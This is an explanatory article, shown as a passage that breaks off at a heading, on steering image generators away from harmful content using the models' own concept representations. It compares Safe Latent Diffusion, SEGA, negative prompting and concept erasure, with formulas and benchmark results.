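# Using a model's learned representations of harmful concepts to align generation with human preferences, and the limits of this approach

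## What is the idea, and where does it come from?

Generative AI models learn to make pictures or text from large collections of both, which developers gather mostly from the internet. Those collections contain pornography, hate and violence, so a model trained on them can produce similar material, sometimes when nobody asked for it. The model also learns an internal representation of what such material looks like. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) proposes using that representation to prevent harmful output. Whoever runs the model can name a concept, such as violence, and steer the image away from it during generation.

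Brack and colleagues conclude that a model's representations of harmful material, which they call "the world's ugliness", can help to align the model with "human preferences", meaning what people want or will accept in its output. They presented the work at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their target is what the image literature calls inappropriate content, which covers pictures that might offend, insult or threaten a viewer, or otherwise cause anxiety. They tested the method on 11 openly available image generators, making more than 1.5 million images, and it reduced the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged for every generator. Closely related methods exist for language models, where the target is usually toxicity (rude, hateful or abusive text).

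### What the models compute

Most of the image generators in question are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates what to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats this around fifty times until the picture is clean. Each estimate depends on the user's text, called the prompt, so the same starting noise can become a dog under one prompt and a cat under another. A developer can also compute the estimate for the word "violence". Steering methods combine such estimates to move the picture toward the prompt and away from the unwanted concept.

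A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Steering here means changing those probabilities, or the internal numbers that produce them, while the model is writing.

Both kinds of model internally convert their input into long lists of numbers. A representation is the pattern in those numbers that encodes something, such as the concept of violence. Each list corresponds to a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where texts with related meanings lie close together. If the points for violent and peaceful sentences differ consistently along some line through that space, that line is a concept direction, and moving along it makes the concept more or less present.

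Researchers test whether a concept can be read from the numbers a model computes by training a probe, a deliberately simple classifier, on those numbers. OpenAI used one while preparing the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, to estimate whether a given image came from the full dataset or a filtered version of it. The company ran the images through a small existing model called CLIP, which relates pictures to text, and trained a linear probe (one that only weighs the numbers and adds them up) on the output. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model's own output may not depend on it. Much of the argument over steering is about whether it does.

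### The rival approaches

The most direct alternative is data filtering, which removes harmful material before the model learns from it. For *GLIDE* (2021), an early text-to-image model, OpenAI removed images of people, violent objects and two hate symbols (the swastika and the Confederate flag). Brack and colleagues object that filtering on this scale can affect the model's abilities in unexpected ways. They add that "inappropriate" has no fixed meaning because it varies with culture, period and application, and that each new definition would require filtering the data again and training a new model from scratch.

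OpenAI encountered one of those unexpected effects. It trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and gave both the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively. The filters against sexual and violent images had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%, probably in part because the original data showed women more often in sexualised contexts. When OpenAI gave extra weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer, both shifts shrank to about one per cent. Because OpenAI could correct most of the side effect once it had found it, the cost of retraining is the stronger part of the objection. OpenAI had filtered strictly because teaching a model something new later is much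 easier than making it forget.

A different approach trains a finished model a little further so that it forgets a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, did this using only the concept's name. Brack and colleagues grant that this takes fewer resources than training a new model, but object that it still fixes one definition of harm for every user. Gandikota and colleagues argue that a permanent change is an advantage, because anyone with a copy of an open model can switch off steering but not an erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) casts doubt on that permanence, since further training can bring an erased concept back. Like steering, erasure depends on the model having already learned the concept, because it uses the model's own response to that concept as the training signal.

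Hosted services also commonly check prompts for banned words and scan finished pictures before showing them. Brack and colleagues object that harmful pictures often follow from harmless prompts. Their evidence comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the immediate forerunner of their proposal, for which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts by real users that were likely to yield inappropriate pictures. A standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic. Brack and colleagues reproduce one prompt that contains the word "happy" but led the generators to produce disturbing faces. Word lists also block harmless prompts. The Intercept (2023) reported that DALL·E 2 blocked "abortion pills", and that Midjourney, another image generator, refused to draw a placenta for a woman who wanted the picture as a gift for a cell biologist. Brack and colleagues also point out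 that discarding a finished picture after scanning it wastes the computation used to make it and leaves the user with nothing.

The complaint about word lists is now dated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes language models that check each request against a written policy, and another model that reasons about the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the result. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, an unsafe picture got through in about 1% of cases. The complaint that users are left with nothing is still more relevant, since the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts in that test and returned a safe picture for 10.4%. Steering would have given most of those users an altered picture, though it might be of little use to someone who wanted only pornography. OpenAI also filters its training data. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's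 tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), but the system card does not list steering by the generator's own concepts among the safeguards.

### Early work on moral associations

The idea is older than image generators of this kind. It began with text, in Kristian Kersting's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and it began with a flaw. Researchers had already shown that models absorb stereotypes from the text they learn from, for example that nurses are women. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, reasoned that the same text should also carry social norms, and they looked for them with a simple device. They took a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a point in space, and gave it a question such as "Should I murder people?" together with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score is the closeness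 of the question to the yes minus its closeness to the no:

score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two points lie in more similar directions. Jentzsch and colleagues averaged the score over ten phrasings of the question. "Smile" scored 0.35, "murder" −0.52 and "harm" −0.73.

The scores rank actions sensibly, but they can't be read directly as judgements of good or bad. The 50 verbs that the researchers took as examples of good behaviour averaged almost zero, so the boundary between good and bad lay near −0.2. When they asked what to put in the toaster, "bread" scored 0.62, "old pizza" 0.49 and "my hamster" 0.39, only 0.10 below the pizza. The paper's main statistic, a correlation of 0.73, also needs care, because it compares the score with a second measure computed from a different language model, not with human judgements.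 The researchers had also chosen the verbs because they lay at the extremes of that second measure.

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) argued that better language models, such as the then-new BERT, also encode moral values better. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) extracted what they called a "moral direction" from BERT, which is a good example of a concept direction. They put 54 good, bad and neutral verbs into "Should I…?" questions. They then used a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the axis along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. That axis accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The moral score of a new phrase is its position along the axis, rescaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

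To check the axis against human opinion, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions of 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people from ten countries recruited online. The model's scores correlated strongly with the two groups' answers (0.78 and 0.79), though correlations of this strength still allow some odd results. In the following selection, −1 means that everyone answered no and 1 that everyone answered yes.

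| Action | Model | Darmstadt group | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The model separates killing time from killing people, which no list of bad words could do. But it also places eating meat close to eating humans and rates helping the old as nearly neutral. The two groups of people disagree on meat and guns, so there is no single human answer for the model to match on those questions. When the researchers derived the axis from randomly chosen verbs, its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent, so they needed a rough idea in advance of what to look for.

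Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to steer text generation. As GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated text, they used BERT to score each candidate continuation and removed those below a threshold. On prompts that already leaned toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts fell from 71% to 31%. This is a large effect, although the representation came from a different model than the one generating the text. They published the final version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

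The remaining step was to show that a model could judge its own text. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) gave language models a passage, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. They tested six undesirable traits, using 20,000 passages generated by GPT-2 for each. They measured accuracy as agreement with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier whose toxicity scores had correlated with human ratings at only 0.65 in an earlier small sample. Accuracy by this measure still rose clearly with model size. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest model from another family, T5, with 11 billion, was right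 87.3% of the time.

Schick and colleagues concluded that if a model can recognize an undesired trait and is given a description of it, the model should be able to avoid that trait. They built a method for language models on this reasoning. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues extended the idea to image generation with Safe Latent Diffusion, citing both Schick and colleagues' result and the Darmstadt work on morality as its basis.

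### Five premises

The step from "discern" to "avoid" is shorter on paper than in practice. Spelled out, the argument for steering by a model's own concepts needs five things to be true:

1. The model represents the harmful concept.
2. Someone can locate that representation, or call it up by name.
3. Moving the computation away from it makes harmful output rarer.
4. The move does little damage to anything else.
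5. The model's concept matches what people object to.

These can fail separately. A small model may have no usable concept of toxicity, as the 117-million-parameter model suggests. A larger model may have one, but the researcher may miss it by choosing the wrong verbs. A probe may read the concept accurately from numbers that have little influence on the output, so changing them has little effect. Or the change may work but remove too much, so that a request for a painting of a battle produces a picture of a meadow.

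The argument against data filtering also rests on the premise that the model represents the harm. Schramowski and colleagues write in the Safe Latent Diffusion paper that their intervention would be impossible if the model had not acquired some knowledge of inappropriate content in training, so they advise against removing all such content. A developer who doubts that the model needs to see harmful content to avoid generating it can accept the other premises on the list and still filter.

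The last premise, that the output suits human preferences, is a claim about people. The other four concern the model, and researchers can test them in a laboratory without consulting anyone. Brack and colleagues did not ask people about their preferences. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. By their own account, one classifier tends to flag unobjectionable images, and they set the other to react only to exposed genitals. They described harm to the models with a list of some twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", taken from Safe Latent Diffusion, which had modelled the list on the content policies of services such as DALL·E. In their discussion, they treat aligning a model with user preferences as instructing it on violations of "the safety policies". Both the classifiers and the policies are stand-ins for what users want, though a company's policy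 may be a decent one.

There is also no single set of preferences to match. Schramowski and colleagues observe that an oil painting of a nude may be fine for a professional artist but a problem for a four-year-old child. Brack and colleagues describe harm in a line of text, which an operator can rewrite for each application without retraining anything. This is a reasonable answer to the problem, and the best feature of their proposal compared with its rivals. But rewriting the line only changes which of the model's concepts are used. Removing "nudity" from the list or putting it back doesn't change the pictures the model associates with the word. Those associations come from the training data, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that they may reflect the attitudes of whichever social groups the data represents.

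## How does an image generator steer away from a harmful concept?

Image generators handle negation badly, so writing "no violence" in a prompt may not keep violence out of the picture. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "an exciting Halloween party, no violence", a prompt for which a generator may still produce violent pictures. Steering methods avoid this problem by putting the harmful concept in a separate text.

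The methods do arithmetic on the noise estimates that the model makes at each denoising step. Each estimate is a long list of numbers, called elements. In Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of this work, the elements describe a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The estimate without any text is e(none), the estimate given the user's prompt is e(prompt), and the estimate given a text that names the harmful concept is e(harm). The model makes all three from the same noisy picture, so any difference between them comes from the text.

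### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models already use arithmetic of this kind to follow their prompts. Researchers had earlier strengthened the effect of a label, such as a dog breed, with a separate image classifier, which they had to train specially on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without it. During training they discarded the label at random for some of the pictures, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a label and without one. Text-to-image models do the same with captions. To generate a picture, the model makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

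guided = e(none) + g × [e(prompt) − e(none)]

The number g is the guidance scale. At g = 1, the formula returns e(prompt). Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt made, which makes the pictures clearer but less varied. Li and colleagues use g = 7.5 in all their experiments.

The formula can be justified by Bayes' rule, which implies that the probability that a label fits a picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the label, divided by the picture's probability without the label. If the model's estimates were exact, the difference between e(prompt) and e(none) would therefore show how to change the picture so that the prompt fits it better, and the generator would be acting as its own classifier. If "violence" replaces the prompt, the same difference shows what would make the picture more violent, at least as the model has learned the word.

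Steering by a model's own concepts relies on the difference between two of the network's estimates. Ho and Salimans point out that these estimates aren't exact, and that their difference is in general not the signal that any real classifier would give. The theory therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, so evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

### Negative prompting

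Guidance always moves the picture away from something. In the standard formula that something is e(none), the model's idea of a picture in general. Negative prompting, which users of Stable Diffusion adopted as an everyday tool, puts the unwanted concept there instead:

guided = e(harm) + g × [e(prompt) − e(harm)]

Negative prompting needs no extra computation, since the model still makes two estimates per step. Its drawback is that it shifts every element away from the harmful concept, whether or not the user's prompt was leading toward the concept in that element. Subtracting the standard formula from the negative-prompting formula leaves (1 − g) × [e(harm) − e(none)], so with a guidance scale g of 7.5, the shift is 6.5 times the concept's own push, in the opposite direction. Because the strength depends on g, an operator who raises g to make the picture follow the prompt more closely also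 pushes it further from the harmful concept.

Schramowski and colleagues object that negative prompting offers no fine control and always produces a picture significantly different from the original. They also argue that users need the negative prompt for their own purposes, such as removing an unwanted object, and lose it if the operator uses it for safety.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the standard formula and subtracts a safety term, γ, inside the brackets:

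guided = e(none) + g × [e(prompt) − e(none) − γ]

γ = μ × [e(harm) − e(none)]

The bracket in the second line is the concept's push, and the factor μ sets how much of it to subtract from each element. μ is zero wherever e(prompt) − e(harm) is at or above a threshold λ, so the method leaves those elements unchanged. Elsewhere, μ is the absolute difference between e(prompt) and e(harm), multiplied by a safety scale s and capped at 1. The model makes three estimates per step instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs.

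The original paper gives a different formula for the cap. Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the scaling factor to avoid spoiling the image, but their equation contains max(1, …), which would make 1 the smallest value instead of the largest. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), which adapts SLD to a different kind of generator, reports that the released software takes the minimum and that the printed "max" is a mistake. This reading fits the rest of the original paper, which describes large safety scales as harmless because they only set more values to 1.

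An example with two elements shows how the methods differ. The example uses a guidance scale of 7.5, a threshold of 0.01, a safety scale of 1,000 and no momentum (a refinement explained below). The two elements have the same estimate without text and the same estimate with the prompt, and differ only in the estimate for the harmful concept.

| | Element one | Element two |
|---|---|---|
| e(none) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
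| e(prompt) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| e(harm) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Plain guidance | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Negative prompting | −1.00 | 0.95 |
| SLD | −1.40 | 1.60 |

In element one, e(prompt) − e(harm) is −0.20, which is below the threshold, so SLD acts. Multiplying the gap of 0.20 by 1,000 gives 200, which the cap reduces to 1. The safety term is therefore the concept's full push, 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −1.40. With "max" in place of the cap, the factor would stay at 200 and the result would be about −598, which would ruin the picture. In element two, the difference is +0.10, which is above the threshold, so SLD changes nothing, whereas negative prompting changes both elements.

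So where SLD acts, it pushes harder than negative prompting, by 7.5 times the concept's push instead of 6.5. Elsewhere it doesn't push at all, which makes selective editing possible. If the harmful concept affects only some elements of a picture, the rest can stay as the prompt would have made them.

This selection is crude because it tests which estimate is larger, when what matters is whether the prompt and the concept push the same way. If every sign in element one is flipped, the estimates become −0.10, −0.30 and −0.50. The prompt still leads toward the harmful concept as strongly as before, but e(prompt) − e(harm) is now +0.20, so SLD leaves the element at −1.60. With a small threshold, SLD can therefore miss elements that contribute to the harm. It may also change elements in which the prompt wasn't pushing toward the concept at all.

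**Warm-up and momentum.** The early denoising steps lay out the composition of the picture and the later ones fill in detail. SLD therefore waits for a number of warm-up steps before applying the safety term, so that it revises an existing layout and doesn't produce a different picture from the start. The danger is that something harmful and large takes shape while the method is waiting. Momentum is meant to deal with this. The method keeps a running average, ν, of past safety terms and adds a share of it, m, to the current one:

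γ(now) = μ × [e(harm) − e(none)] + m × ν(now)

ν(next) = β × ν(now) + (1 − β) × γ(now)

The average starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If the push in an element stays at 0.40 at every step, the safety term grows toward 0.40 / (1 − m), which is 0.57 for m = 0.3 and 0.80 for m = 0.5. The average therefore strengthens the correction for elements that keep moving toward the harmful concept and has little effect on brief fluctuations.

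**The unsafe text.** SLD's list of harmful terms begins "hate, harassment, violence, suffering, humiliation" and also includes nudity, blood, drug use, theft and weapons. The model turns the whole list into one estimate, so an operator can't steer more strongly away from nudity than from weapons. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used open software library, shows how to read and edit the list. The library also returns the list in use with each picture, which meets Schramowski and colleagues' request that anyone using SLD state openly what it suppresses.

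**The four settings.** Schramowski and colleagues recommend four combinations of the numbers above, from mild to drastic.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum share m | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood, but not severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic pictures but leave it in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and each of the two stronger settings adds more clothing, up to something like a dress. Schramowski and colleagues suggest the maximum setting for sensitive uses, such as services for children, and recommend scanning the finished pictures as well.

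Despite its large values, the safety scale matters less than the threshold, which Schramowski and colleagues call the most vital parameter. At medium strength, a gap of only 0.001 between the two estimates reaches the cap, so the scale works almost like an on-off switch. At the maximum setting, the threshold is so high that nearly every element falls below it. The factor μ is then close to 1 almost everywhere, and without momentum the formula reduces to e(none) + g × [e(prompt) − e(harm)]. This differs from negative prompting only in the first term, which explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that the maximum setting often changes pictures about as much as negative prompting does. The maximum setting therefore loses most of the selectivity that distinguishes SLD.

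### Semantic Guidance

The Darmstadt group soon replaced SLD's test with a simpler one. Semantic Guidance, which they introduced in *SEGA* (2023) and which goes by the same abbreviation, can add any concept to a picture or remove it. For removal, the formula is:

guided = e(none) + g × [e(prompt) − e(none)] − k × [e(harm) − e(none)]

The method applies the last term only to the elements where the concept's push is largest, whether upward or downward, and sets it to zero for the rest. The researchers found that these pushes follow a bell curve, with most values near zero and a few far out on either side. The outlying 1 to 5% of elements were enough to make the desired change, though altering the style of a whole picture took about 10%.

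SEGA fixes the sign problem. With an illustrative strength of k = 5 and a cutoff that element one passes, SEGA changes that element from 1.60 to −0.40. It changes the sign-flipped version, which SLD missed, from −1.60 to 0.40. The strength k is also independent of the guidance scale g. However, the test no longer uses the prompt, so SEGA edits the elements that matter most to the concept even if the prompt was leading somewhere else. Warm-up and momentum work as in SLD.

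SEGA can also handle several concepts at once, each with its own text, strength, cutoff and warm-up. The paper demonstrates this by starting from a portrait of a king, subtracting "male" and adding "female" to get a queen. In principle, an operator could use these separate settings to treat nudity strictly and weapons leniently. In their comparison of generators, Brack and colleagues instead used SLD's single list for both SEGA and negative prompting.

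*SEGA* tests whether several edits to a face interfere with each other, with people judging the results. Glasses, a smile, curls and a beard all appeared in 91% of 55 pictures that had none of them before. A second combination (no smile, makeup, a hat and a female face) succeeded completely in 76% of 45 pictures. The edits interfered little, but faces are an easy case because their features have fixed places and clear names. When the method was used to remove specific objects from a scene, people judged only 30% of the removals successful, partly because it often reduced the number of objects without eliminating them. This matters for harmful content, because an operator may still not want to show a picture that has less blood in it.

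SEGA's direction for a concept also transfers only between pictures that start from the same random noise. SEGA computed the direction for "glasses" on one portrait and added it to the generation of others. The people in those portraits then wore glasses too, even when the style changed from photograph to drawing. With new noise, the model has to compute the direction again.

### A fixed direction inside the network

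Li and colleagues looked inside the network, rather than in its output, for a direction that doesn't need recomputing. Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which compresses its input down to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Earlier work had shown that adding a suitable list of numbers at the bottleneck changes the picture in a meaningful way, such as putting a smile on a face. But it was difficult to find the right list for a concept chosen in advance.

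Their solution is to let the model work out what is missing from a description. To find the direction for "female", they generate pictures with the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then add noise to these pictures and have the model estimate that noise given only "a photo of a face", plus an adjustable vector at the bottleneck. The model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the vector, c, to make the error as small as possible:

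minimise over c the average of ‖noise − e(shorter prompt, c)‖²

Since the shorter prompt lacks the information "female" and the pictures contain it, the vector has to supply it.

For safety, Li and colleagues learn a vector for the opposite of a harmful concept. To get an "anti-sexual" vector, they generate pictures of "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then train the vector so that the model can reconstruct those pictures from "a gorgeous person" alone. Learning a vector for "sexual" and subtracting it worked less well. At generation time, the operator adds the safety vector to the model's bottleneck at every step, without using any text about harm. The vector still depends on text, because Li and colleagues used prompts and a negative prompt to make the training pictures, so it reflects whatever the model associates with "sexual".

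A fixed vector applies to every prompt and every starting noise and requires no third estimate, and an operator can combine it with SLD. It works less well for broad concepts. Li and colleagues had difficulty learning a single vector for "safety", so they learned one for each category of inappropriate content. Adding the vectors for abstract categories such as "hate", which take many visual forms, improved safety but damaged the pictures more. They kept only two vectors, one against sexual content and one against violence, and relied on these to cover some of the other categories.

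### Erasing the concept from the weights

All the methods so far leave the trained weights untouched, so the operator has to apply them every time. Concept erasure, which Gandikota and colleagues proposed as a permanent alternative, uses the same arithmetic to produce a training target. They begin with the goal of making a picture less probable the better the concept c describes it:

new probability of a picture ∝ original probability / (probability that c describes it)^η

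The exponent η sets the strength. Applying Bayes' rule as in classifier-free guidance, and translating probabilities into noise estimates, they arrive at:

target = e(none) − η × [e(c) − e(none)]

This is guidance with the sign reversed. For the first element in the example above, with η = 1, the target is 0.10 − (0.50 − 0.10) = −0.30. The new model should learn to output −0.30 for the harmful text, where the original model outputs 0.50.

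Training uses two copies of the model. The copy being trained partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen original then makes two estimates for that noisy picture, one with the name and one without, and the formula combines them into a target. Training moves the first copy's own estimate, given the name, toward that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. The edited model can then generate pictures without safety text or an additional estimate.

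The result depends heavily on which weights Gandikota and colleagues adjust. Text enters a U-Net through its cross-attention layers, so adjusting only these erases the concept mainly when the prompt names it. This works well for an artist's style, because the model stops imitating Van Gogh on request and other styles barely change. It works less well for nudity, because many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. For nudity, they adjust the other layers, which shape the picture whatever the prompt contains. This erases the concept more broadly but also does more damage to other concepts. When they erased Van Gogh this way, other artists' styles lost some of their character. This is an example of entanglement, in which one concept's direction overlaps with those of others.

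*CRCE* (2025) traces the underlying limitation to the training target, which covers only the named concept and ignores related and unrelated ones. Later methods add terms that protect these other concepts or include them in the erasure. Researchers still use the original recipe for comparison, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which studies what happens when a developer erases one concept after another.

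### Which generators allow it

Guidance-based steering needs a model that can make estimates for the same unfinished picture under different texts, and normally also without any text. The 11 generators that Brack and colleagues steered all use classifier-free guidance but differ in design. They include DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, and Paella, which works on a compressed picture made of discrete codes. Training with some captions missing may not be essential, since *No Training, No Problem* (2024) presents a form of guidance that works on finished models without such training.

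Steering also requires a model that can interpret the text describing the harm. Brack and colleagues obtained their lowest rates of inappropriate images with MultiFusion, which uses the same image-generating network as an early version of Stable Diffusion but a stronger language model to process the text. They attribute the result to the stronger language model, which is plausible, but they compared whole systems and did not isolate its effect.

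Many newer generators use flow matching. Instead of estimating the noise, their networks estimate a velocity, meaning how the noisy picture should change to become a clean one. The same arithmetic works with velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of Gandikota and colleagues' method that applies the negative guidance to velocities. It also describes a method that treats concepts as directions in the velocities and needs no training.

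Distillation is a bigger obstacle. Developers can make a generator faster by training a copy to output the guided estimate directly, with the exaggeration of the prompt's effect built in. If the copy no longer makes a separate e(none), negative prompting has nothing to replace and SLD has no baseline for measuring the concept's effect. An operator could still run the copy on the harmful text and subtract the result, but strengths and thresholds tuned on the original model might not work, because both estimates would already contain the exaggeration. Erasure looks better suited to distilled models, because a developer can in principle erase the concept before distilling.

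Autoregressive generators build a picture one token at a time, the way a language model writes text. Liquid, for example, makes a picture from 1,024 tokens, each standing for a small patch, usually in order from the top left to the bottom right. For every position, the model gives each possible token a score. Shakibania and colleagues applied the steering formulas to these scores in three such generators. They kept negative prompting unchanged but dropped warm-up and momentum from SLD. Warm-up would leave the top of the picture unprotected, and momentum makes no sense when each step produces a new patch instead of refining the same ones. They also lowered SLD's safety scale to 3 and raised its threshold to 1, because scores vary over a much wider range than noise estimates.

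The simplified SLD performed unevenly. On one set of risky prompts, a detector found nudity in 46% of Liquid's unsteered pictures, 25% with SLD and 18% with negative prompting. For Janus-Pro, another of the three models, the figures were 62%, 50% and 18%. On the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from real users, SLD raised Janus-Pro's rate from 14% to 20%. Shakibania and colleagues were testing SLD against their own method, but they tried over 100 combinations of settings for it, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the results. SLD's advantage over negative prompting in diffusion models evidently doesn't always carry over to other models.

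Their own method, Obliviate, extends erasure to these generators. It uses Gandikota and colleagues' formula with scores in place of noise estimates, but that substitution alone fails. In a diffusion model, e(c) and e(none) are estimates for the same noisy picture. If an autoregressive model generates one picture with the harmful text and another without it, the two soon have little in common, and the difference between their scores reflects much more than the concept. Training on that difference ruined the model's pictures before it removed the concept. Obliviate therefore generates one picture with the harmful text and computes scores with and without that text at each position in it. It then trains the model to match the target probabilities of all possible tokens at every position, because many different tokens can produce nearly the same patch.

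On the same risky prompts, Obliviate left nudity in 4% of Liquid's pictures and 18% of Janus-Pro's, where it did no better than negative prompting. Bloody scenes were harder to erase than nudity in all three generators. The wording of the harmful text also mattered a lot. In Emu3-Gen, the third generator, erasing "nudity" left an average detection rate of 28% across four sets of prompts, and a longer description listing several kinds of sexual content cut this to 5%. For a brand, the shorter text worked better. Erasing "Coca-Cola logo" left the logo in 4% of pictures, while a detailed description of its white lettering on red left it in 91%. A long list like SLD's may therefore suit a broad idea such as inappropriate content, but an operator can't tell from the text alone how much of a concept it will remove.

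## How well does this work in image generators?

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, "inappropriate image prompts" (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues built to test Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). It consists of the 4,703 user prompts described earlier. To collect them, the researchers searched Lexica, a public collection of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying" and "drug use", and kept the prompts behind the top 250 results for each. The searches covered seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Lexica compares the keyword with the picture and ignores the prompt's wording, which helps to explain why only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic, although many produce disturbing pictures. A prompt's toxicity correlates only weakly (0.22) with the share of inappropriate pictures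 it yields.

Schramowski and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and run two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, on each image. Q16 covers a wide range of content. It learned from images that people in the United States had rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"), and it flags images whose average rating it predicts would be below 2.5. Because Q16's training images included little nudity, the researchers added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and set it to flag only exposed genitals. They count an image as inappropriate if either classifier flags it.

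### Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The first test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022 with largely unfiltered training data. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged.

| Category | No steering | Negative prompt | SLD weak | SLD medium | SLD strong | SLD maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
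| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

SLD's strong setting removed two thirds of the flagged pictures, and its maximum setting removed more than three quarters. Negative prompting did about as well as SLD's medium setting, so SLD does better only at its two stronger settings. The maximum setting gives the most informative comparison, because it often alters pictures about as much as negative prompting does but left half as many flagged.

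The 9% is hard to interpret, because Q16 is overcautious. Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of harmless pictures they wrongly flag, at roughly the same 9%. Suppose that a share p of the pictures is really inappropriate and that the classifiers catch all of these. Then:

flagged = p + 0.09 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives 33% without steering, 10% with a negative prompt, 4% at the strong setting and 0% at the maximum. By this estimate, the strong setting removes 87% of the inappropriate pictures, a larger reduction than in the raw figures.

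The calculation assumes that the classifiers miss nothing, but *UnsafeBench* (2024), an evaluation of image classifiers, reports 58 hateful pictures that Q16 passed as safe. The calculation also assumes the same false-positive rate for every kind of picture, although Q16 tends to flag pictures in which steering has already toned down the offending content. The 9% therefore shows that flagged pictures have become about as rare as the classifiers' false alarms, but not how many pictures are still harmful.

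Steering made image quality slightly but measurably worse. Schramowski and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are statistically closer to a reference set. The FID rose from 14.4 without steering to 18.3 at the strong setting and 18.8 at the maximum. Steering barely changed how well the pictures matched their captions.

Such scores don't always agree with people's judgement, so the researchers also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used DrawBench, a set of 200 general test prompts. Participants compared steered and unsteered pictures side by side and said which had higher quality and which fitted the caption better, or that they had no preference. They rated the steered picture as good or better in quality in 62 to 64% of cases, and in fit in 59 to 61%.

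Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer the steered pictures, perhaps because steering adds cheerful details such as happy pets. The combined percentages can't establish that, since people choosing at random among the three answers would pick "better" or "equal" 67% of the time. The percentages are some evidence that steering does little damage to ordinary requests. The claim about human preferences is that steering makes offensive pictures more acceptable, and the participants didn't judge that.

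### Eleven generators

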